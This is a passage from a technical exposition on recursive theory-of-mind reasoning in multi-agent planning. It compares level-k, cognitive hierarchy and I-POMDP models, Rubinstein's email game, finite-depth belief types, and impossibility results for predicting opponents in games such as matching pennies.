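That second gap reflects the design of the order-0 agent as much as the value of theory of mind. The agent learns separately about every board, and there are $5^{25}$ possible boards, so it never learns anything useful and keeps asking for all the chips in return for none. An order-0 agent that learned roughly how many chips people want in exchange could probably have closed part of the gap without considering anyone's goals.

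Against rivals that used theory of mind themselves, orders 2 and 3 each brought a further gain, but order 4 brought no significant one. On the unchanging board, however, when both rivals moved from order 0 to order 2, their own gains fell from about 15 points each to 14.4, while the third player's rose from 21.4 to 28.1. Each rival had a reason to reason more deeply, but when both did, the result was mostly better offers to the third player.

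Partners with a shared goal, by contrast, need to become predictable to each other. In *Higher-order Theory of Mind in the Tacit Communication Game*, de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2015) studied pairs in which only the Sender knows where both players' tokens should end up on a small grid, and it can tell the Receiver only by how it moves its own token. An order-0 pair can easily get stuck. If the Receiver responds to a message by moving to the wrong tile, the Sender expects the same message to produce the same move next time, but the Receiver has just ruled that tile out. An order-1 Receiver can do better with an unfamiliar message because it realises that the Sender would have reused an old message for an old goal.

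First- and second-order theory of mind could help pairs settle on a code faster, but the benefit depended on which player reasoned at the higher order, and in some cases pairs did better at lower orders. De Weerd and colleagues don't expect theory of mind to help much once a pair has a working code.

### Weighing another step against its cost

Economists have a model of how people might settle on a depth. In the account of Alaoui and Penta (2014), in *Endogenous Depth of Reasoning*, a player behaves as if comparing the value $v(k)$ of the $k$-th step of reasoning with its mental cost $c(k)$, and stops at the first point where the next step costs more than it is worth:

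$$\hat k = \min\{k : c(k) \le v(k) \ \text{ and } \ c(k+1) > v(k+1)\}$$

The player looks only one step of reasoning ahead, because nobody can evaluate a thought before having it. It may therefore stop just before a step that would have made the whole game clear.

The value of a step depends on the payoffs. In one version of the model, it is the most that a player could gain by switching from its current action, for any action of the opponent:

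$$v(k) = \max_{a_i,\,a_j} \big[\, u_i(a_i, a_j) - u_i(a_i^{k-1}, a_j) \,\big]$$

Here $u_i$ is the player's payoff and $a_i^{k-1}$ is the action it would choose after $k-1$ steps.

Alaoui and Penta tested the theory with a game in which two players each pick a whole number from 11 to 20 and receive that many tokens. A player who picks exactly one less than the other gets a bonus of 20 tokens, and if both pick the same number, each gets 10 extra. Someone who ignores the opponent picks 20, one step of reasoning leads to 19, two steps to 18, and so on down to 11.

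By the formula, the first three steps are worth 18, 18 and 21 tokens. If the bonus is 80 instead of 20, the first four are worth 78, 78, 81 and 82. Suppose these four steps cost a player the equivalent of 10, 15, 30 and 90 tokens. The player stops after two steps with the small bonus, since the third would cost 30 and is worth only 21, and after three with the large bonus.

How far the player can reason isn't yet how it plays. If the player expects the opponent to take $K_j$ steps, and thinks the opponent judges it correctly, it plays at level

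$$k = \min(\hat k,\; K_j + 1)$$

A player who expects the opponent to reason only one step, whatever the bonus, picks 18 in both versions of the game, even though the larger bonus led the player to reason further. A player who thinks the opponent reasons more deeply plays at its own limit of reasoning. Strzalecki's framework rules out that belief and takes the limit as given.

The experiment had 120 students at a university in Barcelona. Alaoui and Penta divided half of them by subject, into science and humanities students, and the other half by their scores on a test of logic puzzles. Students knew which group their opponent came from and didn't see any results until the end. These are the average numbers they picked, where a lower number suggests more steps:

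| Opponent | Science or high score, bonus 20 | Science or high score, bonus 80 | Humanities or low score, bonus 20 | Humanities or low score, bonus 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone from the same group | 17.3 | 16.8 | 16.9 | 15.6 |
| Someone from the other group | 17.7 | 17.1 | 16.8 | 15.6 |
| Someone from the other group who was playing within that group | 18.0 | 16.9 | 16.9 | 15.5 |

The larger bonus lowered the average by a statistically significant amount in all six comparisons. The evidence on beliefs is weaker. With the small bonus, science and high-scoring students picked higher numbers against the other group, as the theory predicts if they expected that group to reason less, but only the difference between 17.3 and 18.0 is clearly significant. With the large bonus, this pattern disappeared. Alaoui and Penta suggest that these students expected the other group to think just as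 hard once enough money was at stake, a plausible but post hoc explanation.

The drop with the larger bonus doesn't have to come from extra thinking either. Suppose a student gives the opponent a 35% chance of picking 20, a 40% chance of picking 19 and a 25% chance of picking 18. With a bonus of 20, the student's best choice is 19, which earns 30 tokens on average compared with 28.5 for 18. With the same beliefs and a bonus of 80, the best choice is 18, which earns 52.5 on average compared with 51 for 19. The larger bonus makes it more important to land one below the opponent's most likely number than to keep one more guaranteed token. The experiment therefore shows that stakes affect how people play, but it is weaker evidence that stakes affect how deeply they reason.

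The averages alone are also a poor measure of depth. Picking at random gives an average of 15.5, so a few confused students could lower a group's average and make the group look like deeper reasoners. This could explain why the humanities and low-scoring students picked lower numbers than the others.

The payoffs may be the most useful result for a designer. Choosing 17 (three steps of reasoning) or 18 (two steps) earned the most, while the equilibrium choice of 11 earned the least in nearly every condition.

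### A procedure for choosing the level

Unlike the player in Alaoui and Penta's model, the designer of an artificial agent can test deeper levels in simulation before deciding whether they are worth the computation.

1. List the opponents the agent is likely to meet and give each a rough probability. Include some that follow a habit or a fixed routine, since these are the ones a deep reasoner tends to misjudge. Measured levels are a starting point for human opponents, but they vary between games.
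2. Play the agent at each candidate level against each of these opponents and record the scores in a table like the first one in this section. Weight the columns by the probabilities and compare the rows. Go at least two levels past the last improvement before stopping.
3. Work out what the improvement is worth over the whole interaction. This depends on the stakes, the number of turns, and whether the opponent can affect the agent's rewards at all, which it can't on the last turn of the two-agent tiger game.
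4. Compare that figure with the cost of the computation, and with what the same computing time would gain if the agent used it to plan further ahead, to consider more models at the levels it already has, or to improve level 0.

In the right half of the second rock-paper-scissors table, going from level 1 to level 3 gains 0.33 points a round. If the agent considers four models at each level and can't reuse any solutions, the number of problems to solve rises from 5 to 85. If we deduct 0.05 points for solving each problem, the agent loses 4 points for the extra 80. The total gain exceeds 4 points after 13 rounds, so the two extra levels are worth adding for a match of 100 rounds but not for a match of 10.

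Some problems appear only once the agent is in use. The level is probably too low if:

- the opponent changes its play soon after the agent changes its own habits, in a way that none of the agent's models predicts
- the agent keeps scoring less than it could guarantee without modelling anyone, which in rock-paper-scissors is an average of zero from random play

Frequent surprises are a less clear sign that the model needs another level, because a bad level-0 model or a wrong guess about the opponent's rewards also causes them. It makes sense to check for these errors first, since correcting them takes much less work than adding a level.

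The level is probably too high if:

- removing the top level hardly ever changes what the agent does
- the agent's belief settles on opponents well below the highest level it can represent
- a simple count of the opponent's past moves predicts the next one just as well
- the agent loses to simple opponents that a shallower version of it would beat

The last of these doesn't always require removing a level. If the agent started out nearly certain that its opponent was sophisticated, giving more weight to the lower levels may be enough.

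## What cutting off the hierarchy changes

In some games, a model that stops at level 3 is a rough version of the infinite model, and each added level brings it closer. In other games, the finite model gives a different answer from the infinite model however many levels the designer adds.

### The email game

Ariel Rubinstein's 1989 email game is the best-known example of such a disagreement. Two generals in different places face a common enemy, which is equally likely to be strong or weak. In Strzalecki's version, a joint attack on a weak enemy earns each general 1, and staying out earns 0. A general who attacks alone, or who attacks a strong enemy, gets −2.

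Only general 1 learns whether the enemy is weak. If it is, her computer automatically emails general 2's computer. Each computer then automatically confirms every email it receives, including confirmations, until an email is lost. Each email has a probability $\varepsilon$ of getting lost. When the exchange stops, each general sees how many emails his or her own computer has sent and decides whether to attack.

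If it were common knowledge that the enemy was weak, the generals could attack together and neither would regret it. After a long exchange they come close to this. Both know that the enemy is weak, both know that both know it, and so on for many layers. But generals with unlimited reasoning never attack. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the argument goes as follows:

1. If general 1 has sent no emails, she knows that the enemy is strong and stays out.
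2. If general 2 has sent none, either the enemy is strong or the first email got lost. The probability that it is strong is $1/(1+\varepsilon)$, or 0.91, so attacking earns him at most −1.73. He stays out.
3. If general 1 has sent one, either her email or his confirmation got lost. Her email is the likelier loss, with probability $1/(2-\varepsilon)$, or 0.53, because he sends a confirmation only if her email arrives. If her email got lost, he has sent none and stays out. Attacking therefore earns her at most −2 × 0.526 + 0.474 = −0.58, and she stays out.
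4. If general 2 has sent one, either his confirmation got lost, in which case general 1 has sent one and stays out, or her next email did. The probabilities are the same as in step 3, so he stays out too.

Steps 3 and 4 then repeat for every larger number of emails. A more reliable connection doesn't help, because the probability in step 3 never falls below one half, and a general needs to be at least two-thirds sure that the other will attack. If only one email in a thousand got lost, the first 100 would all arrive about 90% of the time when the enemy was weak, but the generals would still not attack.

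### Why bounded reasoners can attack

Strzalecki starts with level-0 generals who always attack. A level-1 general stays out after sending no emails and attacks otherwise. The first hard choice comes when a level-2 general 1 has sent one email. If it got lost, a level-1 general 2 will stay out but a level-0 general 2 will attack. If she assigns probability $q$ to level 1, the other general stays out with probability $q/(2-\varepsilon)$, so she attacks if

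$$\Big(1-\frac{q}{2-\varepsilon}\Big) - \frac{2q}{2-\varepsilon} > 0, \qquad \text{that is, if} \qquad q < \frac{2-\varepsilon}{3}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the threshold is 0.633. Under the predecessor rule, $q$ is 1, so she stays out. Under the Poisson weights with mean 1.5, $q$ is 0.6, so she attacks. The next table continues the calculation to show how many emails each general must have sent before attacking.

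| Level | General 1, predecessor rule | General 2, predecessor rule | General 1, Poisson weights | General 2, Poisson weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| 100 | 51 | 50 | 2 | 1 |

Under the predecessor rule, the required number of emails rises without limit, so no number is enough for players of every level. Under Poisson weights, it stops rising at level 3. Either general at level 100 is still fairly sure of facing someone at level 0, 1 or 2.

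Strzalecki proves that if beliefs meet a condition he calls *nondiverging beliefs*, there is a number of emails after which every player attacks, whatever their level. The condition requires every increasing sequence of levels $k_0 < k_1 < k_2 < \dots$ to contain a level $k_n$ whose players assign a probability below $(2-\varepsilon)/3$ to opponents at level $k_{n-1}$ or higher. This means that deep reasoners can't all be nearly certain that others reason almost as deeply. Every cognitive hierarchy meets the condition, because the weight on high levels shrinks as the levels rise. The predecessor rule fails it, but a mixture that gives weight $\alpha$ to the predecessor rule and the rest to a cognitive hierarchy meets it if $\alpha$ is below $(2-\varepsilon)/3$.

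The result can hold even when some players have no bound. Strzalecki adds a share $\delta$ of unbounded players who know the true proportions. Attacking after enough emails would earn such a player $(1-\delta) - 2\delta$ even if all the other unbounded players stayed out. This is positive when $\delta$ is below one third, so the unbounded players attack too.

The outcome also depends on how level-0 players are assumed to behave. Strzalecki's result still holds if they stay out for the first $m$ emails and attack after that, however large $m$ is, or if they attack at random with a probability above two-thirds. But in many level-k models, level-0 players choose each action equally often. A level-1 general would then expect −0.5 from attacking a weak enemy and would stay out, and so would every level above. An I-POMDP would give the same result if its level-0 planner expected the other general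 to attack half the time. These models match the infinite one only because of what they assume about level 0.

### Which prediction to trust

In a finite model whose level-0 players attack, a long exchange of emails has much the same effect as common knowledge. Sharing 4,000 layers of knowledge instead of 40 makes no difference to the generals. Rubinstein found this closer to common sense than his own result, and a designer can seldom check anyone's fortieth-order beliefs.

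The finite model doesn't approximate the infinite one. With Poisson weights, adding levels never restores the prediction that both generals always stay out. With the predecessor rule, players at a high enough level stay out for any given number of emails, as unlimited reasoners would, but players at any given level attack if the exchange is long enough. An agent that attacks after 50 emails because its model stops at level 3 will lose 2 points if the other general is an unlimited reasoner. If it stays out when facing an ordinary person, it will probably forgo 1 point.

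Strzalecki cites an experiment that Colin Camerer described in 2003, in which people played a version of the game repeatedly with changing partners. In the early rounds very few stayed out, and nobody did after seeing six or more messages. In later rounds people required more and more messages before attacking, until they required more than the experiment allowed. They may have learned that others reasoned more deeply than they had assumed, or thought harder about the game themselves. Either way, their behavior shifted from fitting the finite model to fitting the infinite one, so an agent that meets the same people many times shouldn't rely on its initial estimates of their levels.

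### How far remote beliefs can matter

Weinstein and Yildiz (2007), in *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements*, prove a general result of the same kind as the email game. It concerns *rationalizable* actions, which are those left after repeatedly deleting every action that isn't a best response to any belief about the other players, with each round assuming that nobody uses the actions already deleted. Often several actions remain, and Weinstein and Yildiz show that a small change in a player's beliefs can then make any one of them the only rationalizable action. A change counts as small if it barely affects the lower orders of belief, even if it completely alters the higher ones.

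Two imaginary chains of generals show how this works. In the first chain, general 0 is sure that the enemy is strong, and every later general is sure that the enemy is weak and that the other general is the previous one in the chain. General 0 stays out, so general 1 does too, and so on up the chain. The second chain is the same except that its general 0 is sure that the enemy is feeble enough for one general to defeat alone, so general 0 attacks, and so do all the later generals. General 10 in each chain believes that the enemy is weak, that the other general believes it, and so on for ten orders. These two generals' beliefs differ only at the eleventh order, yet one must stay out and the other must attack. A model that keeps only five orders of belief represents both generals identically.

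Therefore, when a theorist uses an extra principle to choose between rationalizable actions, such as picking the equilibrium that is best for everyone, the choice is not robust to small errors about beliefs. According to Weinstein and Yildiz, only predictions that hold for every rationalizable strategy are robust. They extend the result to repeated games in *Robust Predictions in Infinite-Horizon Games*. If the game can produce certain payoffs, and they give each player at least what that player can guarantee, then some slight change in beliefs makes them the only rationalizable payoffs.

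These results need a large set of possible beliefs. The second chain, for example, works only if somebody could think that the enemy is weak enough for one general to defeat alone. Penta (2013) points out that the 2007 theorem in effect drops every assumption that payoffs are common knowledge, which is often a stricter test than necessary.

In other games, a finite hierarchy is a good approximation. Weinstein and Yildiz, in *Impact of Higher-Order Uncertainty*, identify a stability condition under which the maximum effect of beliefs above order $k$ on equilibrium actions shrinks exponentially as $k$ grows. Suppose two players each want to name a number halfway between an unknown quantity from 0 to 100 and the other player's number. Each player's best choice gives a weight of 1/2 to their own estimate of the quantity, 1/4 to what they expect the other's estimate to be, 1/8 to the next order,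 and so on. All the orders above the fifth together can move the choice by at most 100/32, or about 3 points, and those above the tenth by at most about 0.1. Each general, by contrast, has to choose between attacking and staying out, so a high-order belief that changes one choice can change every choice that depends on it.

A designer needs only a few levels if a small change in one player's expected behaviour produces a smaller change in the other's best response. If a best response can jump, the omitted levels may determine the outcome.

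### Players who cannot tell deep types apart

The I-POMDP and the level-k models both truncate beliefs by assuming that others have shallower beliefs. Kets (2014), in *Finite Depth of Reasoning and Equilibrium Play in Games with Incomplete Information*, instead allows a player of depth $k$ to face opponents whose beliefs are as deep as the player's own or deeper, but the player can't distinguish between opponents who differ only in their beliefs above order $k-1$. Formally, each type has a σ-algebra, the collection of events it can assign probabilities to, which excludes events that depend on finer distinctions.

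Kets illustrates this with two players who have four types each. The unknown state in the table is the strength of the generals' enemy. Each type is certain of everything in its row.

| Type | The enemy is | Infinite version: the other general is | Depth-2 version: the other general is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weak | Type 1 | Type 1 or 2 |
| 2 | Weak | Type 3 | Type 3 or 4 |
| 3 | Strong | Type 2 | Type 1 or 2 |
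| 4 | Strong | Type 4 | Type 3 or 4 |

Types 1 and 2 both believe that the enemy is weak, but they disagree about what the other general believes. In the depth-2 version, a type-1 general is sure that the other general is type 1 or type 2, so she is sure that he thinks the enemy is weak. She assigns no probabilities to the two types, not even 50–50, so she can't say whether he thinks that she believes the enemy is weak.

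This affects which strategies can be part of an equilibrium. If the other general's types 1 and 2 act differently, a type-1 general can't calculate what she would earn by attacking. Kets calls the other general's strategy incomprehensible to her. In an equilibrium of a finite-depth model, every strategy must be both a best response and comprehensible to the other player.

When these types play the generals' game, types 3 and 4 stay out because they think the enemy is strong. Type 2 stays out too because it expects to face one of them. The infinite version has two equilibria in which nobody randomizes. In one, nobody attacks. In the other, only the type-1 generals attack, since each is certain of facing another type 1. The second equilibrium disappears in the depth-2 version because it requires types 1 and 2 to act differently.

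Kets proves a general result in each direction:

- Every equilibrium of a depth-$k$ model is also an equilibrium of an infinite (Harsanyi) model, provided that the infinite model has exactly the same beliefs up to order $k$ and that this is common belief. More depth gives a player no new way to profit by deviating, and it makes strategies easier to comprehend.
- The reverse fails. For every depth-$k$ model in which order-$k$ beliefs could matter, and for every such infinite model, some game has an equilibrium in the infinite model that the finite one lacks.

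The condition in the first result is necessary. Suppose each general is either 80% or 90% sure that the enemy is weak and can't tell which of these two types the other is. Both types can attack in equilibrium, since the less confident one expects 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 from a joint attack. But if these generals are part of a larger infinite model, where a chain of beliefs like the one in the email game leads to someone who is sure that the enemy is strong, the generals can no longer attack in any equilibrium.

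A researcher can therefore study players of depth $k$ by working with an infinite model and keeping the equilibria in which actions depend only on beliefs up to order $k-1$. Sometimes there are no such equilibria. Kets doesn't consider this a flaw, since some strategies are too complicated for players with limited depth to reason about, and suggests that a non-equilibrium model may be more reasonable in such cases.

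Limited depth has opposite effects in the two approaches. It lets Strzalecki's generals attack when unlimited reasoners wouldn't, but prevents Kets's type-1 generals from attacking when unlimited reasoners could. The effects differ because a bottom-up agent replaces what it can't reason about with an assumption about level 0, so it always gets an answer. Kets's players make no such assumption, so they can rely only on behaviour that doesn't depend on what they can't reason about.

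The bottom-up construction suits an agent that has just met a stranger, because it needs no agreement between the players. But two level-2 agents will both be wrong about each other, because each assumes the other is at a lower level. Two of Kets's depth-2 players can be right about each other, and the theorist doesn't have to choose a level 0, but does have to assume that the players have reached an equilibrium. Kets argues that limits on depth can matter even for experienced players, because experience with a game doesn't remove uncertainty about what others privately believe.

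*Quotient Spaces of Boundedly Rational Types* (Cianciaruso and Germano, 2011) truncates in a third way, by merging a player's own types when they differ only in high-order beliefs, so that the player can't tell them apart. In the email game, general 1 would count her emails up to some number $m$ and treat anything above that as "many". Suppose general 2 attacks once he has sent more than $m$. If general 1 knows only that she has sent many, she thinks the probability that he has sent $m$ or fewer is just $\varepsilon$, so attacking earns her $1 - 3\varepsilon$, or 0.7 with $\varepsilon = 0.1$. If she kept an exact count, she would always think it more likely than not that her latest email had got lost. Only one of the generals needs this limitation, and the other can be an unlimited reasoner.

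### Finite-level equilibrium over time

Kets's players act once. In *On Markov Games Played by Bayesian and Boundedly-Rational Players*, Chandrasekaran, Chen and Doshi extend the approach to games with many turns, which they call Bayesian Markov games. Both players see the physical state and each other's past actions, but neither knows the other's type or some fact that affects the payoffs.

In one example, a robot and a human collect food. They can pick up one item together, which is worth 1.5 to each, or the human can pick up a different item alone, which is worth 1. The robot doesn't know whether the human dislikes working with robots. If the human does, the shared item is worth only 1 to the human. A human without this dislike should go for the shared item only if the robot is at least two-thirds likely to help.

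After each turn, a player updates the probability of each group of types by Bayes' rule. This works because comprehensible strategies make all the types in a group act alike. A *Markov-perfect finite-level equilibrium* has three requirements:

- every player has types of some finite depth $k$
- each strategy is comprehensible to the other players, whatever the number of turns left
- each strategy is a best response from every point in the game onwards

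An I-POMDP agent uses lower-level models to predict what the other players will do. Here the predictions come from the equilibrium itself, so the program has to find all the players' strategies together. Chandrasekaran and colleagues search the comprehensible strategies for a combination in which every player is playing a best response. The search takes time exponential in the number of players and turns. With five turns and 64 combinations of types, it took more than a day, but merging types that behave identically cut this to 53 minutes.

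Researchers compared the two kinds of equilibrium in a two-turn game in which two senders share a broadcast channel. The finite-depth players could distinguish opponents by what those opponents believed about the payoffs, but not by their higher-order beliefs.

| Largest gain a player could make by deviating | Equilibria with finite-depth types | Equilibria with infinite-depth types |
|---|---|---|
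| 0 (exact, without randomizing) | 3 | 6 |
| 0.17 | 12 | 21 |
| 0.33 | 17 | 36 |

Every finite-depth equilibrium in this game was also an infinite-depth equilibrium, as Kets's first result implies. Limiting depth ruled out at least two-fifths of the infinite-depth equilibria.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues expect the two sets to coincide as depth increases, because deeper players divide the types into finer groups. This is plausible when there are finitely many types, since fine enough groups contain one type each. But it can't be true of every game because, as Kets notes, some infinite models have equilibria that can't be reached at any finite depth.

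### How much of the hierarchy a single game needs

A fixed cutoff may be the wrong way to simplify the hierarchy if the designer already knows which game the agents will play. In *Strategic Type Spaces*, Gossner and Veiel (2026) keep only the differences in belief that affect which actions are rationalizable in a particular game. For each type, they record which actions survive each round of deletion.

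In the generals' game, a general 1 who has sent 50 emails can still justify attacking after 99 rounds but loses that option in round 100. One who has sent 500 emails loses it in round 1,000. No single cutoff works for every type, but the record of which actions a type can justify in each round is simple. It starts at "both actions" and either stays there or switches permanently to "stay out" after some number of rounds. A machine with two states can generate every such record.

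Gossner and Veiel prove that a finite machine exists for every game with finitely many players, actions and states. A player with $n$ actions can lose some of them at most $n-1$ times, so only the stretches of rounds between losses can be long. These stretches can affect later rounds in only finitely many ways. By contrast, a full belief hierarchy becomes more complex with every order.

The machine can need more than two states. In one of the paper's examples, two players want to choose the same action unless the state of the world is bad, in which case each has a different action that is always best. Which action a player ends up with depends on whether the wait is an odd or even number of rounds. Two types can therefore agree on a hundred orders of belief and still take opposite actions because one has to wait one round longer. A two-state machine cannot represent this difference, but a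 machine that also tracks odd and even rounds captures it exactly.

This is a more precise simplification than a strategy level, but it is less useful to a planning agent. When several actions survive every round, as they do if the enemy's weakness is common knowledge, the record doesn't show which one the other player will choose. A game with several turns fits the framework only if each complete plan counts as one action, which soon makes the list of actions very long.

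## What it means to be boundedly optimal

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi write that an agent with a finite strategy level is "only boundedly optimal" and could fail to predict a more sophisticated opponent. They don't define the term, but their value equation implies a definition. Solving a level-$l$ model gives agent $i$ a policy

$$\pi_i^* \in \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_{s,\,m_j} b_i(s,m_j)\, V(\pi; s, m_j), \qquad m_j \in M_{j,l-1}$$

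where $V(\pi; s, m_j)$ is the total reward that $i$ can expect from policy $\pi$ if the world starts in state $s$ and $j$ behaves as model $m_j$ predicts. No other policy has a higher expected value under $i$'s own beliefs. That is the whole guarantee. The real opponent doesn't appear in the formula, so $i$ may earn far less than it expects.

The guarantee partly covers the real situation if $i$ considers it likely. Suppose $i$ gives the true state and model probability $w$, and changing policy can alter the total reward by at most $D$. Then $i$'s policy falls short of the best response by at most $D(1-w)/w$, because a larger loss in the true case would outweigh anything the policy could gain in the others. With $w = 0.9$, the shortfall is at most a ninth of $D$. With $w = 0.5$, the bound is $D$, which adds nothing to the limit already assumed, and with $w = 0$ the guarantee gives no bound.

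The warning about more sophisticated opponents is also too narrow, because a level-$l$ agent has no model of an opponent at its own level either.

### The best program for a machine

Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian gave "bounded optimality" a different meaning in 1995. They call a program bounded-optimal if no other program running on the same machine would do better, on average, in the environments the agent will face. Their bound is the machine's speed and memory, whereas Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's is the set of opponents the agent can represent. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi assume that the agent solves its model exactly, however long that takes.

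Russell and Subramanian's definition also depends on the environments the agent actually faces, while an I-POMDP solution is optimal relative to the agent's beliefs. An agent can therefore be boundedly optimal in Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's sense while running a program that performs poorly in those environments.

### A matcher that loses every round

In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails at the same time. The matcher wins a point if the choices agree and loses one if they differ, and the opponent gets the opposite score. Suppose a level-1 matcher considers two possible opponents, one that plays heads 70% of the time and one that plays tails 70% of the time. It initially considers them equally likely, and it plays heads when it is indifferent. The real opponent is at level 2. It knows the matcher's beliefs and its rule for ties, so it predicts each move and plays the other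 side.

| Round | Probability that the opponent prefers heads | Forecast of heads | Matcher plays | Matcher expects | Opponent plays | Matcher gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Heads | 0 | Tails | −1 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.42 | Tails | +0.16 | Heads | −1 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Heads | 0 | Tails | −1 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.42 | Tails | +0.16 | Heads | −1 |

In round 2, the matcher's forecast of heads is 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42, so tails seems worth 0.58 − 0.42 = 0.16 points. The opponent then plays heads, which cancels the evidence from its earlier tails and returns the matcher's belief to 0.5. The belief alternates between 0.5 and 0.3 forever. Just before each round, the matcher expects to win 0.08 points on average, but it loses 1 point every time. Before the game, it expected to learn its opponent's habit and win about 0.4 points a round from then on.

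Tossing a fair coin would give the matcher an expected score of 0 against any opponent that can't foresee the toss. But the matcher believes this would lower its expected score by 0.08 points a round, so given its beliefs, it is right not to toss the coin.

Russell and Subramanian's definition can favour a program that tosses a coin over the matcher. In a long match, the matcher gains about 0.4 points a round against opponents with a 70% habit and loses 1 point a round against the level-2 opponent. If more than two in seven of its opponents are level-2, the coin-tossing program does better on average, and it needs hardly any computation.

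The matcher fails less badly when both players are at the same level. Suppose the opponent is also at level 1, with the same two hypotheses about the matcher and the same rule for ties, but tries to avoid a match. The matcher wins the first round, loses the next two, wins three, loses four, and so on, because each player keeps looking for a fixed habit in an opponent who is reacting to that player's moves. The average score tends to zero, but the streaks in which one player is badly wrong keep getting longer.

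### Why another level does not help

A level-3 matcher that correctly models its level-2 opponent wins every round, but a level-4 opponent that correctly models the matcher can beat it. Each higher level can beat the one below it in the same way, as in rock-paper-scissors.

The underlying problem is that the matcher's moves are predictable, and solving an I-POMDP at any level tends to make them predictable. Agent $j$ can't react to $i$'s move on the same turn, so if heads is worth 0.16 more than tails, tossing a coin instead of choosing heads loses half of that difference on average. Randomizing is therefore never better than the best single action, and is equally good only when there is a tie. If the level-1 matcher tossed a coin whenever it was indifferent, it would break even in those rounds and lose the others, for an average of −0.5.

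Adding better models at the same level doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose the matcher starts by assigning a 1% probability to its opponent tossing a fair coin. After 100 rounds, that probability has risen to 98%, because a fair coin fits an even split of heads and tails better than either 70% habit does. The matcher now has the correct long-run frequency and expects to roughly break even, but it still loses every round. Whenever tails is one ahead, the small probability left on the two habits makes it choose tails, and the opponent knows this.

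The designer might notice that the opponent's moves were tails, heads, tails, heads, and add a two-state controller that plays this pattern as a model of the opponent. The controller fits the opponent's past moves perfectly. But adding it changes how the matcher plays, and an opponent that models the new matcher will stop alternating.

### Impossibility results

No forecasting method is accurate against every opponent. *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (Nachbar 1997) proves this briefly in a footnote to the working version. For any method that uses past moves to assign probabilities to an opponent's two possible next moves, there is an opponent who always plays the move with the lower assigned probability, or either move if the probabilities are equal. The forecast is then off by at least one half in every round. The argument applies to both Bayesian and non-Bayesian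 methods, however much computation the forecaster uses.

Ken Binmore made a related argument about computer programs in 1987. He modelled rational players as Turing machines (idealized computers) that receive a description of the opponent's machine and have to work out how to respond. A perfectly rational machine would give the right answer for every opponent, but no machine can do this, because an opponent can run the machine, find out what it predicts, and do something else. The predicting machine must then either give a wrong answer or run forever. The argument assumes that the players can read each other's programs, and it doesn't rule out a machine that succeeds against most opponents.

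Reading an opponent's program isn't enough even when the opponent doesn't read yours. In 1996 John Nachbar and William Zame proved that in many repeated games with discounting, including the prisoner's dilemma, some strategies that a program can play have no best response that a program can play. A made-up game shows how this can happen:

- In each round, the agent picks A or B as a guess at what the next program on an endless list will print.
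- The opponent runs the programs slowly in the background and fines the agent a point whenever one prints the letter that the agent didn't pick.
- A program that never prints a letter costs the agent nothing.

The best response is to guess right about every program that ever prints a letter. No agent that is itself a program can do so, because the list includes a program that runs the agent's guessing procedure on its own code and prints the other letter. The agent can still come close by running each program for a long time before guessing, because it will then be fined only much later, when discounting has made the fine small.

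Nachbar's main theorem doesn't depend on computers. Nachbar supposes that each player has a set of "conventional" strategies, such as all those with a limited memory. An economist who wants to explain how players learn to play an equilibrium would want each player to be able to learn to predict any conventional opponent, and to have a conventional strategy that is a best response to its beliefs. The set should also be *neutral*, meaning that the economist hasn't tailored it to produce an equilibrium. Among other things, a neutral set treats both players alike, includes trivial variants of its strategies (such as the same strategy with heads and tails swapped), and includes a deterministic version of any strategy that randomizes.

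Nachbar proves that these requirements conflict in matching pennies, rock-paper-scissors and many other repeated games, though some of the games need the further condition that the players care little about the future. In matching pennies, for any deterministic strategy the matcher uses, some opponent strategy beats it every round, and neutrality requires the opponent's set to include such a strategy. If the matcher could learn to predict this opponent, it would notice that it was about to lose and play the other side of the coin, so its original strategy can't have been optimal. Allowing conventional strategies to randomize doesn't remove the conflict, because if a randomizing strategy is a best response, so is every deterministic strategy that it mixes.

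As a result, each player chooses a strategy that the other was certain it wouldn't choose. For example, the level-1 matcher is sure that its opponent has a fixed habit, but neither player has one. In *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, a later version of the work, Nachbar (2003) calls the strategy that defeats a given strategy its "evil twin" and shows that the conflict persists even if players only need to be approximately optimal and may randomize.

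Nachbar claims only that caution isn't enough to ensure that learning succeeds, not that learning must fail. Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, reduces the obstacle further. For play to converge to an equilibrium, players only have to be able to learn to predict optimal play, not every conventional strategy. This is possible in many of the games that Nachbar's theorem covers, including coordination games. Matching pennies is harder, probably because one player's gain is always the other's loss.

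In a 2006 paper, Adam Brandenburger and H. Jerome Keisler showed that some combinations of beliefs are impossible. Say that Bob *assumes* something if it is his strongest belief, meaning that it implies all his others. Then the following can't be true: Ann believes that Bob assumes that Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong. Both possible cases lead to a contradiction. If Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong, then his assumption about her is right, and she can see that it is. If she doesn't, his assumption is wrong, and she can see that too.

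Brandenburger and Keisler use this to prove that no model of two players' beliefs can contain every belief expressible in first-order logic. This is consistent with Pintér's result that every belief hierarchy is a type, because Pintér's hierarchies consist of probabilities built up layer by layer, while the paradox requires a statement about a player's whole set of beliefs at once.

### The comparison with Gödel and the halting problem

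Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi attribute the limits on their agents to self-reference, and call the impossibility "very similar" to Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the halting problem. The halting problem is a good comparison for the arguments about programs, because Binmore, like Turing, takes a procedure that supposedly always works and builds a program that runs the procedure on itself and does the opposite. Gödel's theorem is a looser match, because it is about what a formal system can prove. Brandenburger and Keisler compare their own result to Russell's paradox, about the set of all sets that don't contain themselves.

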